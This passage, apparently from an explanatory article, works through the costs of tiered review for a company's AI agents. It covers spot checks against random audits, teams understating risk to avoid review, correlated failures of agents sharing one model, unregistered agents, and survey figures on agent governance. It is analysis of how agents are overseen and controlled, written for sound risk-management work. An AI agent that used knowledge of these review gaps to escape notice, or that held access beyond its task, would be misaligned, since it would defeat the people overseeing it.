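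The single hour of review probably can't cut an ordinary low-tier agent's losses by 75%, but a reviewer can use it to list the agent's credentials and confirm its tier. Suppose the checks find one misfiled agent, and 200 hours of review then halve its losses, saving the company $50,000. The extra review costs about $30,000, so the company gains about $20,000. The 70 checks cost $10,500, so finding one such agent every other year nearly covers them, even without counting savings in later years.

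For the same money, the company could give 7 randomly chosen agents a 10-hour audit each. A particular misfiled agent would have a 10% chance of being chosen, so the short check is better at finding it if it works more than 10% of the time. Random audits are still useful for finding out what the short check misses. Seven clean audits would be weak evidence, however, because even if 23 of the 70 agents were in the wrong tier, there would be about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The company would learn more by pooling several years of results, or by auditing more of the agents that can change data or send things outside the company.

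Some teams may understate the risk to avoid review. If a team has to spend its own time on review, getting a high-risk agent into the lowest tier saves it 199 hours. With a 10% chance of an audit, the penalty for getting caught would have to be about 2,000 hours before the team could expect to lose time by understating the risk. Few companies would impose such a penalty, so companies need to make understating the risk harder or less rewarding.

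Someone outside the team could base the tier on the credentials the agent holds. This would also catch honest mistakes, since most respondents to a survey described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. A central budget could pay for the review, so a high tier costs the team less. Publishing assessments, as Canada does, lets outsiders spot some wrong answers.

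Each low-risk agent placed in the top tier costs almost $30,000 a year in unnecessary review, so a scoring formula that puts most agents there would eliminate the savings from tiering.

### Low-tier agents that fail together

The expected loss is the same whether agents fail separately or together, but the worst years are much more expensive when they fail together. Suppose the $200 expected loss for each low-tier agent comes from a 1% yearly chance of losing $20,000. The expected loss for all 70 agents is then $14,000 a year. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is less than 1 in 1,000. If they all run on one model and a bad update breaks every agent at once, the company loses $1.4 million in one year out of 100.

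This is why Nagaraj and Lee want limits for whole fleets of agents. When a group of agents shares a model, tool or set of instructions, the company can also test the shared part thoroughly once and try each new version on a few agents first. The least expensive protection may be a way to switch off every agent that uses a particular model.

Reusing approved designs saves review time but makes shared failures more likely. The consulting firm BCG recommends fast approval for familiar uses with proven safeguards. It estimates that at least 75% of requests could need no prior approval, up to 20% could need only a quick review, and 5% to 15% would need a full review. But a company's fiftieth refund agent can lose as much money as its first, and a flaw in the standard design would affect all fifty. BCG also recommends keeping an inventory of AI uses, which would help the company find the affected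 agents.

### Agents that nobody registered

An agent missing from the inventory has no tier and gets no review. Suppose the company with 100 registered agents has 20 more that it doesn't know about, each with the average expected loss of $7,640. The company's true expected loss is then $916,800 instead of $764,000. Close review of the top two tiers covers 82% of that loss, but the company would still report 98%.

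BCG warns that slow approval leads teams to avoid it and use AI without telling anyone. A quick, easy route for low-risk agents should therefore get more agents registered as well as save time. Asking teams to come forward won't reveal every hidden agent, so a company could also compare its inventory with its bills for AI models, its list of active credentials and its network logs.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents. Many agents also keep their credentials long after anyone needs them. In another of the alliance's surveys, which Roval AI summarises, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. Some of the organisations without a real-time registry may still keep a list that they update every few months.

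Surveys by companies that sell related services had similar results. Okta, which sells software that manages agents' access, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they had permission to do. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed about 500 organisations and rated only about 30% of them at level three or higher out of four for agent governance.

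Figures on tiering are hard to find. The closest is Deloitte's finding that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature governance of agents. Its examples of mature governance include clear limits on which decisions agents can make alone and which need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. An organisation with good tiers but poor monitoring might therefore count as immature, so the share that tier their agents could be higher than 20%. It could also be lower, since a company can require approval for some decisions without ranking its agents.

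Surveys are even less helpful on how often agents fail. The subtitle of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) calls agent incidents "now common" in enterprises. About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident, while those in IBM's survey averaged 54 a year. IBM's broad definition of an incident probably explains much of the gap. Organisations that don't know which agents they have will also miss some of the incidents those agents cause.
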